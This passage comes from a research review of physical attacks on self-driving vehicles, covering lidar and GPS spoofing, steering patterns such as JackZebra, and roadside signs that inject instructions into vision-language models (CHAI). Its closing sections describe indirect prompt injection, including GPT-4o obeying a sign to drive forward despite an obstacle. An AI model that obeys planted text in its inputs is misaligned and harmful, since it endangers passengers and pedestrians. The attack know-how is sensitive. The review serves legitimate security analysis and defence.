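### Copying a half-hidden car

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues removed the need for that knowledge. They first tested whether the earlier attack transferred between models. They optimised 20 sets of points that fooled a newer version of Apollo, but none fooled the other two models, PointPillars and PointRCNN.

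The researchers then examined why 60 points could pass for a car when a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Cars that are far away or partly hidden behind another vehicle also return few points, and detection models learn to recognise them. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant cars from recorded data and moved them to 5 to 8 metres in front of the lidar, with nothing in between. All three models still detected every car, with almost the same confidence as before.

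A nearby car in full view can't return so few points. The models recognised the shape but did not check whether anything explained the missing points. An attacker can therefore copy the points of a half-hidden car from public data, or generate similar ones from a computer model of a car, without knowing anything about the victim's neural network. Sun and colleagues tested this on about 15,000 point clouds from KITTI, a public collection of driving data. When more than 60 points were injected, the attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on all three models.

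They inserted these points digitally, within the limits of their laboratory equipment, which could reliably create up to 200 points. Their physical tests were only preliminary. An attack counted as a success if the model detected a car, and the experiment included no tracker or planner that might have discarded the detection.

Defences can use the same physical inconsistency. A real car blocks the laser pulses that hit it, but a fake one made of a few dozen points lets most of them through to reflect off the road or objects behind it. The team's first defence, CARLO, checks for empty space inside a supposed car and for points behind it. It reduced the attacks' average success rate to 5.5 per cent without changing the detection models. The second, SVF, is a redesigned network that makes more use of the view from the lidar's position, which shows more clearly which objects block others. It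 reduced the rate to 2.3 per cent.

Retraining the existing models on fake cars helped far less. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent for PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent for PointRCNN, and both models became much worse at detecting real cars that were hard to see.

### Newer lidars and moving vehicles

*WIP: Practical Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that earlier studies had tested only the VLP-16 lidar and not considered the protections in newer models. The VLP-16 fires its lasers in a fixed sequence, so an attacker can predict when each reflection is due. Some newer lidars vary the timing. If each pulse is shifted by a random amount of up to 100 nanoseconds, false points meant for one distance scatter over about 15 metres. With pulse fingerprinting, a lidar gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and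 rejects light that lacks it.

Takami Sato and colleagues tested lidars with protections against spoofing in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2024). According to a survey, *Navigating Threats* (2024), the protections made it harder to create a chosen shape from false points, but the study also introduced a way to remove objects without synchronising with the lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) gives the study's strongest results as about 7,000 false points across 83 degrees and the removal of almost all real points across 80 degrees. The 7,000 false points are more than three times as many as a real nearby car returns. CARLO and SVF may perform worse against this spoofing equipment because Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker could create at most 200 points.

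Removing an object from the lidar's point cloud takes less precision than creating a false car. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a method called high-frequency removal, in which the attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then picks up several false returns, and the point cloud becomes close to random noise. Varying the lidar's timing is a weak defence because the attacker doesn't need to hit any particular moment.

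Researchers disagree about how well fingerprinting works. Nagata and colleagues describe it as promising against both false points and the removal of real ones. The 2026 paper on reconstruction argues that existing protections still leave serious failures, such as a missed pedestrian. Both assessments may be right, because a filter could reject most of the false light and still leave too few real points to detect a person. The 2026 paper proposes using a neural network to rebuild the scene from the full light signal, because the point cloud no longer contains enough information after an attack.

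In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds and tracks a lidar on a moving vehicle and keeps the laser pointed at it. They designed the system for high speeds and long distances. They also designed a removal attack against lidars that use pulse fingerprinting.

The team ran its removal test at 5 km/h, to avoid damaging the site, on a vehicle equipped with Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. A licensed driver drove the vehicle on a private road at night, and the team kept other people away. The test used a real vehicle outside the laboratory, but at that speed the vehicle moved only about 1.4 metres per second, so it was much easier to follow with a laser than a car in traffic would be.

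### Shifting a vehicle's estimated position

Lidar also helps a vehicle work out where it is. In a common method called scan matching, software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a map or an earlier scan. Let *T* be a trial position and heading, *p*ᵢ a point in the cloud, and *e*(*Tp*ᵢ) the gap between that point, once moved by *T*, and its nearest match. The software looks for the *T* that minimises the sum of the squared gaps:

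*E*(*T*) = Σ *e*(*Tp*ᵢ)²

On a street with long plain walls, the scan fits well at only one distance from the walls, but sliding it along them barely changes *E*. A single signpost may then be the only thing that fixes the vehicle's position along the street. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues developed a score that shows where a route depends on such landmarks and whether they are close enough together for one attacker to affect them all. Places with buildings on every side are safer because the lidar can still match the parts the attacker doesn't reach. Operators can use the same score to find weak places on their own routes.

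The researchers tested the attack outdoors, from up to 50 metres away, on a moving ground vehicle with a 32-laser lidar. They measured how far the attack shifted the path estimated by each of three widely used localisation programs.

| Program | Error after removing real points | Error after adding false points |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

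A car touches the lane line after drifting about 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, so all these errors would matter. However, they are errors in estimated position, not distances that a car drove off course. Conditions also favoured the attacker. The vehicle followed a known route and located itself by lidar alone, and the team limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to make some parts of the course more vulnerable than others.

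In simulation, adding false points generally caused larger errors than removing real ones, but outdoors, removing real points caused larger errors. The equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers because synchronising it with the lidar was difficult.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extend the attack to cities and indoor spaces, where older methods often fail, by changing the false shapes over time. They also propose a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with dead reckoning, which calculates movement from measured acceleration and rotation, neither of which a laser affects. They report that the defence accurately detects the attacks and reduces the position error. Dead reckoning accumulates errors, so it is better suited to detecting a sudden false movement than to replacing lidar on a long journey.

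### When a second sensor helps

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can stop an attack on a single sensor, but its effect depends on how the system handles disagreement between sensors. Suppose a car has a camera and a lidar and acts only on objects that both detect. A false object in the lidar data alone then has no effect, but an attacker can hide a real object by fooling either sensor. If the car acts on anything that either sensor detects, an attacker must fool both sensors to hide an object but only one to make a false object appear. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian, although its radar detected nothing, followed the second policy.

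Real systems often weight their sensors instead of using such simple rules. A common method gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose lidar locates a car to within 0.1 metres and satellite positioning to within 1 metre. Their weights are 100 and 1, so a false signal that shifts the satellite position by 2 metres moves the combined estimate by only about 2 centimetres. In a place with few landmarks, the lidar's typical error might rise to 1 metre. The weights would then be equal, and the same false signal would move the estimate by 1 metre, enough to take the car over the lane line.

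When a vehicle combines data from several sensors, an attacker can try to make the compromised sensor determine the result. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of sensor attacks, describe one attack that altered only lidar data, in an area chosen so that the lidar determined the combined result. Another attack used a physical object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. Cao and colleagues note that sensor fusion works as a defence only if most of the sensors are working correctly.

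Fusion also relies on the sensors' data arriving together. Zhang and colleagues used recorded driving data to test BEVFusion, a network that combines lidar and cameras, with the lidar input delayed by one second. The network misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although the camera images were correct. The researchers introduced the delay themselves, but they cite attacks that slow detection by more than eight seconds in some cases.

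A false object that survives fusion must still affect the planner. Zhang and colleagues traced two ways a false vehicle in the lidar data could cause hard braking. In the direct one, the false vehicle appears just ahead and the planner brakes at once. They consider this difficult against modern lidars, especially within 5 metres, because a real object at that range returns a dense set of points that the attacker must imitate. The early studies placed their obstacles 2 to 8 metres ahead.

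In the indirect attack, the false vehicle appears farther away and moves. The tracker follows it, the prediction module forecasts that it will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes for the expected conflict. The attacker can keep the false points at a distance but has to make them move consistently over many frames. According to the survey, this is achievable with existing techniques. That judgement is based on published attack papers, each analysed by two experts, and not on a test on a car.

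To hide an object, an attacker must also sustain the attack, because a tracker keeps the object in its records through a few missed detections. Ordinary software rules can block other attacks. Apollo, for example, smooths the recorded paths of objects before forecasting where they will go, and may make no forecast for objects that barely move. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out may therefore work on a simplified research system but fail on Apollo.

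### Radar and satellite positioning

Automotive radar, which supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. An attacker can imitate those reflections to make a false object appear or change where an object appears to be, or send a strong signal that hides a real object. Zhang and colleagues report attacks that need no prior knowledge of the radar's signal, because the attacker estimates its pattern by observing transmissions. Radio signals weaken with distance, which limits the attacker's range. According to the survey, creating or hiding an object leads to a driving error only if the vehicle relies on radar alone. The evidence that radar measurements can be falsified is therefore stronger than the evidence that a modern car with several sensors would crash or brake. Xu and colleagues put the cost of radar attacks above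 $1,000.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver can lock onto stronger false ones. Xu and colleagues cite an attack on road vehicles that used a pen-sized device, which cost $223 and worked from 40 metres away. Its designers could guide a vehicle to the wrong destination by shifting its reported position a little at a time. Pushing a self-driving car out of its lane is harder, because the car usually checks satellite positioning against lidar and motion sensors. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that still made a system that combines these sensors veer off the road, by sending false signals when the satellite data could override the other sensors. The attacker had to start with small errors and keep increasing them without interruption. Such attacks are often accurate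 only to within metres, because of ordinary noise and the attacker's limited knowledge of the victim's equipment.

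## Printed and displayed patterns that steer a driving model

Many new cars have automated lane centring, which steers the car along a marked lane while the driver watches the road. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, software draws a path midway between them, and a controller turns the wheel to follow the path. An outsider can try to make the car leave its lane by changing how the road looks, so that the network finds lines that bend.

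### Patterns on the road surface

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried this on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system for ordinary production cars. OpenPilot limits how fast the wheel can turn, so a single misread frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, and the pattern has to mislead the network over many consecutive frames. Each small turn also changes the camera's view, so a pattern computed for a car in the middle of the lane may stop working once the car has drifted. The researchers therefore predicted the car's movement and computed the pattern for the views along that path. They assumed the attacker knew the whole system, which is realistic for open-source software.

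The researchers made patterns that looked like dirt on a repaired stretch of road. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. They tried to push the car both left and right in each of 40 recordings of real drives. At least 97.5 per cent of the 80 attempts succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than a quarter of 100 people surveyed said they would take over the steering before it began to work.

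The patterns were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. When they were shortened to 12 metres, the success rate fell to 66 per cent. Sato and colleagues compared this with a simpler trick from an earlier test by the Chinese company Tencent, in which a Tesla on Autopilot followed false lane lines made of white stickers. Tencent put its stickers on a stretch of road with no lane lines. Real markings gave good protection against short false ones. On marked roads, solid white lines drawn over a 12-metre stretch pushed OpenPilot out of its lane in only 2.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent over 36 metres.

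The researchers could not legally put a pattern on a public road, so they tested the parts of the attack separately:

- **The camera:** They printed a road and a pattern at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The system wanted to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees they had predicted. This worked in light of up to 1,210 lux, which is an overcast midday and far dimmer than a sunny afternoon.
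- **The driving:** In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.
- **The real car:** They drove a Toyota Camry past cardboard boxes standing just outside its lane, and it hit them in all 10 runs although its automatic emergency braking was on. There was no pattern on the road, because software fed the errors directly into the steering system.

The Camry test shows what would happen if the pattern worked at full size. It does not show that it would.

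### A screen on the car in front

A pattern on the road affects a passing car for a few seconds and cannot change. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, a system that displays the pattern on a screen at the back of another car, where it stays in view for as long as the victim car follows. The system is meant to lead the victim car to a place the attacker has chosen while the car still obeys traffic lights and drives smoothly. The paper's example targets are a robotaxi passenger who does not know the city and a vehicle carrying cash.

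The attacker prepares a small set of patterns in advance. Each is meant to make the driving model steer at a particular angle, such as slightly left, sharply right or straight ahead. During this preparation, one calculation improves the pattern while a second alters the surrounding scene and the navigation data to make it fail. If δ is the pattern, *c* the conditions around it and *L* the gap between the steering the attacker wants and what the model does, the two calculations together look for

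min over δ of [ max over *c* of *L*(δ, *c*) ]

which is the pattern whose worst result is least bad.

On the road, the lead car films the victim through a rear camera. From the victim's apparent size and position in the image, JackZebra estimates its distance *l* to one side of the attacker's route and the angle Δθ between its heading and the direction of that route. The steering correction it wants is

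Δφ = −*k*₁*l* − *k*₂Δθ

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly it reacts to each error. A victim that has drifted to the left gets a correction to the right, and the screen shows the pattern that comes closest to it. Because the lead car keeps measuring and correcting, no single pattern has to work perfectly. At a red light, the screen goes blank and the victim stops as it normally would.

An outsider could do all of this from their own car. JackZebra does not need the victim's planned route or its model's output. In the main tests, however, the attacker knew the model's weights.

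### What JackZebra achieved in simulation

Sun and colleagues attacked two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, in the CARLA simulator. Both predict waypoints from camera images and navigation data. SimLingo combines an image network with a language model. TCP is a much smaller network and one of the three agents that Wong and colleagues attacked.

The researchers took 13 routes from Bench2Drive, a collection of simulated driving tasks. For each, they drew three routes that the attacker wanted the victim to follow instead. These had one, two or three junctions, and at each junction the victim had to take a different exit from the one it had planned. A hijack succeeded if the victim came within 6 metres of the attacker's endpoint within 10 minutes.

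| Junctions on the route | SimLingo hijacked | TCP hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

These results fit a success rate of about 92 per cent at each junction. If that rate held on longer trips, an attack across ten junctions would succeed a little over 40 per cent of the time. The true figure might be higher, since Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to simulator crashes, narrow roads, and traffic lights that made it hard for the lead car to stay in front. The tested routes were short. In the one run the researchers describe step by step, the victim went straight instead of turning left and reached the attacker's endpoint two seconds after the start.

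As a second measure of the patterns' effect, the researchers checked whether the victim's steering moved in the intended direction after each change of pattern. It did so 73 per cent of the time with SimLingo and about 78 per cent with TCP. Random steering would do so about 50 per cent of the time, so the patterns had an effect, but they controlled the steering less closely than the hijacking rate suggests. The researchers report no runs in which the lead car showed a blank screen or an ordinary picture throughout, so it is hard to tell how often a victim would have followed the lead car anyway.

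The researchers checked whether the driving looked normal by sending the same model along the attacker's route with its own navigation and comparing the two drives. The hijacked car's path was slightly less curved, and it reversed its steering about as often. It braked hard 44 times on average, compared with 97 times in ordinary driving. These counts may refer to frames rather than separate events, since 97 hard stops would not seem normal to a passenger. The hijacked car ran no red lights but violated two of five stop signs, because it stopped behind the lead car and did not stop again at the line. Nobody asked human passengers whether they would notice the wrong turn or the screen of changing patterns about 12 metres ahead.

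Weather affected this attack less than it affected infrared light on signs. On one route, the victim followed the attacker to the end in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the pattern in two of the failures, and a low sun reflected off the back of the lead car and changed the pattern's colours in the third.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer only narrowly. They prepared patterns on one version of TCP and showed them to two other versions with partly different networks. One followed all four test routes to the end. The other completed two and covered 89 and 79 per cent of the remaining two. The researchers did not test whether patterns made for TCP work on SimLingo, or the reverse. An outsider who does not know what kind of model a robotaxi uses would face a harder problem.

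Sun and colleagues tried one defence that blurs the parts of an image where brightness changes unusually sharply, as it does in most computed patterns. It takes about 11 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for driving. On routes with one junction, it cut successful hijacks of TCP from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. But in the four additional failed hijacks, the victim covered 98 or 99 per cent of the attacker's route before drifting away, so the defence hardly changed the victim's path.

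Comparing the car's position with its planned route seems more promising, because a pattern on a screen cannot change a satellite signal. The car would detect the first wrong turn soon after making it. Sun and colleagues recommend that future defences compare the camera with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors, but they did not test such a defence.

### From a Donkey Car to a full-size car

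Sun and colleagues also built a physical version with two small robot cars. The victim was a Donkey Car, a hobby vehicle with one camera and a small, cheap computer called a Raspberry Pi. The computer was too weak to run TCP, so the car sent each image over WiFi to a server, which returned a steering command. The second car drove ahead with a phone on its back as the screen.

The victim had instructions to go straight. In one indoor setting, the pattern for a left turn made it steer 20.5 degrees to the left on average, and the pattern for a right turn 13.1 degrees to the right. In the other setting, the right-turn pattern made it steer 10 degrees to the right. With no pattern, its steering stayed within about 1.5 degrees of straight on average.

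This test confirms that a camera can pick up the patterns from a real screen and that they change real steering, but it leaves out most of what makes JackZebra different from earlier attacks. The phone showed the patterns in a fixed order, so the lead car was not responding to the victim. The victim had no planned route to abandon and met no junctions or traffic, and the longest run lasted less than 18 seconds. Unlike the Donkey Car, a deployed robotaxi carries several kinds of sensor, does its computing on board, and moves fast enough that a late correction has consequences.

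Researchers who use full-size cars tend to give up some other part of the test. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used an Audi Q8 with lidar, six cameras and precise satellite positioning. The models predicted the car's path through real junctions, and the attack shifted the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. The researchers caused these errors by editing the 97 numbers that described the car's surroundings to the model, which no outsider can do. For safety, they also did not let the predictions control the steering, so the Audi never drove the wrong path.

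### How a car absorbs a model's mistakes

Many researchers still measure only whether an attack fools a model. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two object detectors to design a printed patch, then tested it on a third. The third detector scored 32 per cent on a standard accuracy measure with the patch, compared with 57 per cent with a plain grey one. They also used CARLA, but only to produce images, and no simulated car braked or steered based on the detector's output.

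The tracker is the first reason such a result may not change a car's behaviour, as the simulated stop-sign tests showed. Its settings determine how many missed detections it tolerates. Among the settings that Wang and colleagues tried in 2023, Apollo's start tracking an object after four detections in a row and drop it after six misses in a row, while those from a research paper allow 40 misses. If an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. For 40 frames, the chance is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent.

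Hard braking also helps, because it can still stop the car after a late detection of the sign. In simulation at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original attacks made the car run the stop sign in 20 per cent of trials when it braked gently and in none when it braked hard.

Hiding a stop sign helps an attacker only during part of the car's approach. From far away the detector would miss the sign anyway, and once the car is too close to stop, hiding the sign achieves nothing. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns to work best between these two points. Against one detector, the original pattern failed in every run. The new pattern, after an extra adjustment for the lowest speed, made the car run the sign in one of ten runs at 25 mph, eight at 30 mph and all ten at 35 mph. Across six combinations of tracker settings and braking strength, the redesign raised the average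 success rate from 18 to 98 per cent.

The gap between fooling a detector and causing an accident was also much smaller for pedestrians than for stop signs. Wang and colleagues took an existing T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer from a detector and added it digitally to real video. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs before they improved the pattern and in 82 per cent afterwards. The failure of the original stop-sign attacks therefore does not predict how attacks involving other objects would perform.

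Wong and colleagues tested how much each of the safeguards on steering contributes. Their patterns had bent the path that TCP and NEAT predicted, but neither car had left its lane. The researchers then removed the pattern and replaced the predicted direction with a constant left turn. Both cars still stayed in their lanes because their GPS rules overrode the turn. With the rules off, both cars left their lanes, so their controllers had not stopped this constant error. NEAT's controller is still the likely reason that car withstood the pattern itself without its rules. For TCP, the rules alone make a steering attack impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

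The small robot car in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* had no such rules. Its network used the lower half of the camera image to select a point on the road, and a simple controller steered towards that point. When the experimenters projected false lane lines onto the track, the average steering deviation rose from 0.018 to 0.274 on the car's own scale. A basic attack that edited the camera image inside the car's computer produced about the same deviation (0.272), and overwriting the steering command directly produced 0.723. The projection was the only attack tested that an outsider could carry out. The experimenters ran it ten times at walking pace or slightly faster, and did not measure whether the car left its lane.

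### Do end-to-end models lose these protections?

An end-to-end driving model maps camera images to driving actions with a single network. It has no separate tracker to retain earlier sign detections and no separate planner to reject an odd path, so if an attack fools the network, the wrong action might go directly to the vehicle's controls.

Few such models work so directly. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source agents from the CARLA competition between 2019 and 2023. Six predict waypoints and leave the steering to a controller, and the three that output only driving commands date from 2021 or earlier. Wong and colleagues attacked one of those three, Rails, and it stopped for a printed pattern, but so did TCP and NEAT, which have a controller and GPS rules. They give no steering results for Rails, though steering would have been the better test.

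Dividing a driving system into separate stages doesn't always help either. OpenPilot has a lane detector, a path planner, a controller and a limit on how fast the wheel can turn, and the road patterns defeated all of them. Each stage passed on a small error that looked reasonable, and the errors added up because they all pointed the same way. Trackers and steering limits work well against intermittent errors, but a pattern that stays in view and keeps pushing the car in one direction gets past them. JackZebra's screen can stay in view for a whole trip.

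TCP's GPS rules differ from the other safeguards because they use information that the pattern cannot alter. Such rules are as easy to add to an end-to-end model as to any other, and they may matter more than the number of stages, but the evidence from TCP is mixed. Wong and colleagues could not steer it off course with a fixed pattern while its rules were on, whereas Sun and colleagues' JackZebra hijacked it on 34 of 39 routes. The two teams used different versions of TCP and of the simulator, and a pattern that follows the victim and corrects its course is a stronger attack than one fixed in the street. Sun and colleagues do not say whether the GPS rules were active in their version. If they were, JackZebra got past the best safeguard in these studies, perhaps by keeping each error too small to trigger it. Otherwise, its success rate was measured on a car without that safeguard.

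## Written instructions placed where a vehicle can read them

An outsider can put up a sign in plain words instead of a pattern that alters a car's steering but means nothing to a human reader. Some newer driving systems can read such a sign because they contain a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text together and replies in text. Developers want these models in vehicles because they can interpret scenes that rarely appear in driving data. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of 2025 conference slides by Vanhoucke, shows one answering a driver who asks whether he may park in a particular spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday.

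### How a sign becomes a command

A vision-language model has three main parts. An image encoder *f*ᵥ converts the picture *I* into lists of numbers. A tokeniser *f*ₜ splits the written prompt *p* into pieces and converts them into numbers of the same kind. A language model *f*ₗ then processes both together and generates the reply *y*:

*y* = *f*ₗ( *f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*) )

In a vehicle, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, such as a request to choose a safe action, and the picture comes from the cameras. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) calls these the instruction channel and the data channel. Words on a roadside sign are part of the picture, so they arrive through the data channel. But the model has been trained to follow written instructions, and nothing in the picture proves whether a road authority or a stranger wrote the words. If the model obeys them, the attack is an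 indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data as if it were part of the prompt.

### How CHAI designs a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on driving and drone software. The team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, treats a sign as a combination of its words *w* and its appearance θ, mainly the colours of the letters and background. Given photographs *I*₁ to *I*ₙ of the kind of scene the vehicle will meet, they look for the combination that produces the attacker's chosen answer *y*\* in as many photographs as possible:

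max over (*w*, θ) of Σ 1[ *f*(*p*, *I*ᵢ with the sign added) = *y*ᵢ\* ]

The bracket equals 1 when the model outputs the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so a second language model generates short ones and receives feedback on which succeed. A search program then tests combinations of phrase and colour.

The choice of words matters more than the colours, but an attack can fail without the right colours. In the drone-landing task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time. Attacks with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5 per cent of the time in plain colours and 72.8 per cent in optimised colours.

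Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can send test images to the same model and knows the prompt that the vehicle's developers wrote. These assumptions are plausible mainly for a vehicle built on a public model. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes neither assumption and still reports success rates of 70 to 98 per cent in simulation.

### Three tasks and two models

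Burbano and colleagues attacked three systems:

- **Emergency landing:** A drone must choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** DriveLM, a research system, asks the model a series of questions about six camera images and obtains an action such as braking or turning left. The attacker wants a different, dangerous action.
- **Aerial tracking:** CloudTrack, a program for drones, detects cars and asks the model which one matches a description. The attacker labels a civilian car as a Santa Cruz police car.

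Each system ran with GPT-4o and with InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on board. Both models are older than the leading ones of 2026. The team designed the signs using one set of images and tested them on new images. An attack counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | New images, with sign | Images used for the design, with sign |
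|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 66.4% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 92.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

In the driving task, InternVL gave the dangerous answer to a third of the new images even without a sign, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. Almost all of GPT-4o's dangerous answers were due to the sign.

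The team compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a language model chooses the text and its position for one known image and does not refine them further. SceneTAP succeeded 6.3 per cent of the time in the landing task with GPT-4o and 77 per cent in the tracking task. When Burbano and colleagues optimised their own landing signs for single images, success rose to 84.4 per cent on those images but fell to 48.4 per cent on new ones. This matters because an outsider rarely knows the exact image a camera will take.

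### The figures of 92 and 81.8 per cent

Press accounts spread two of these results much more widely than the rest. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, signs made a drone land on an unsafe roof 92 per cent of the time, and a driving system ignored pedestrians in 81.8 per cent of cases.

The 92 per cent figure comes from AirSim, a flight simulator, where the drone's camera view changed as it flew. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. The paper does not name the model used in this test. On still images of crowded and empty roofs, the rate was 72.8 per cent with GPT-4o. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), gives 68.1 per cent for landing, which matches neither figure in the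 current paper.

The 81.8 per cent is the share of answers from DriveLM with GPT-4o that matched the attacker's choice, which could be to proceed, turn or stop. The researchers tested it on street photographs with digitally inserted signs, without a moving car, and not every success involved ignoring a pedestrian. The announcement and the paper's introduction also give 95.5 per cent for tracking, but the highest rate in the paper's results tables is 92.5 per cent.

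The team tested printed signs on a small robotic car in a university corridor, with a second robot blocking its way. The correct answer was to stop. With no sign, GPT-4o's answer was to go forward in 4.3 per cent of cases. A printed sign on the robot in front raised this to 87.8 per cent, and one placed to the side raised it to 92.5 per cent. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4 per cent to 54.3 per cent with the sign in front and 42.1 per cent with the sign to the side. The signs therefore still worked when printed and seen through a real lens in poor light. But the researchers scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, so the rates do not measure collisions.

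### Reading a sign correctly and obeying it wrongly

Stickers that hide a stop sign cause a perceptual error, which a better detector would fix. In the corridor, GPT-4o failed without a perceptual error. Its written reasoning identified the robot ahead, quoted the sign and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but concluded that going forward was safe because the sign indicated so. Better perception would not have helped, and might have made the sign easier to read. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL to signs in new images because it reads text better.

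Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the underlying problem trust boundary confusion. They give the example of three "turn right" signs. One directs a car around a roadblock, one belongs to a car park, and an attacker has placed the third to send the car off a cliff. Because the words are the same, a vehicle can't tell the signs apart by reading them more accurately.

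The team tested seven vision-language models in agents that edited images or handled household objects. Most models could transcribe more than 80 per cent of the text placed in the pictures, but they responded to it differently. In the image-editing task, GPT-4o followed 65 per cent of the helpful notices and 8 per cent of the misleading ones. GPT-5, a newer model, followed none of the misleading notices and only 3.7 per cent of the helpful ones. In a car, a model that ignored nearly all notices might also disregard a warning that a bridge is out.

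A single system can both follow text it should ignore and ignore a sign it should obey. Chang and colleagues edited real street scenes and asked a driving agent to go straight ahead. The agent turned right because a billboard contained an instruction to turn right and an arrow, but it drove on when the scene contained a "Road Closed" sign. These individual demonstrations do not establish how often the agent makes either mistake.

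### Why a car cannot ignore every sign

Besides temporary road signs, a car may encounter other instructions that are missing from its map. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, or a resident may put up a handwritten board to warn of a flooded road. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with flaggers, the workers who direct traffic at roadworks. Deleting all unexpected text from a vehicle's camera images would make it safe from CHAI but worse at handling these situations, which are a large part of the reason for adding a language model.

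Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed every embedded instruction on an image-editing agent that used GPT-4o. It reduced the success of misleading notices to zero, but also that of helpful ones. Their own defence splits the work into three calls to a model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's request and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, either following the notice or ignoring it. Across seven designs of notice, misleading ones succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time, while the agent followed between 81 and 100 per cent of the helpful ones.

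Those results may not hold on the road. The helpful notices were copyright warnings and requests not to edit a picture, which are easy to distinguish from an order to do something else. The defence also makes three model calls instead of one, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could matter in driving. In their driving example, the model with the defence correctly ignored the billboard and stopped for the closed road.

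A forged "Road Closed" sign would be much harder to catch. Its instruction is reasonable, its wording is official, and nothing in the scene contradicts it. Its only flaw is that the person who put it up had no authority to do so, and a photograph may not show that. If the second call classifies the forgery as helpful, the third call discards the passenger's instruction in favour of the sign.

Authentication would address this directly. UC Santa Cruz says the team plans to work on ways of authenticating text instructions, but Burbano and colleagues explain that authentication suits a smart speaker better than a car, because a household can register its members in advance while a car must respond to strangers. A road authority could perhaps add digital signatures to its signs, but a police officer at a crash or the resident with the handwritten board would have none.

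A cruder rule is to let an unverified sign make the car more cautious but never less. The car would stop for an unknown "Stop" sign but ignore a "Proceed" poster if a pedestrian was ahead. This would block the most dangerous of CHAI's driving attacks. It would still let a stranger halt or divert traffic, and would leave a car stuck when a real officer waved it past a red light. None of these teams tested such a rule.

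### Patterns on bus shelters and billboards

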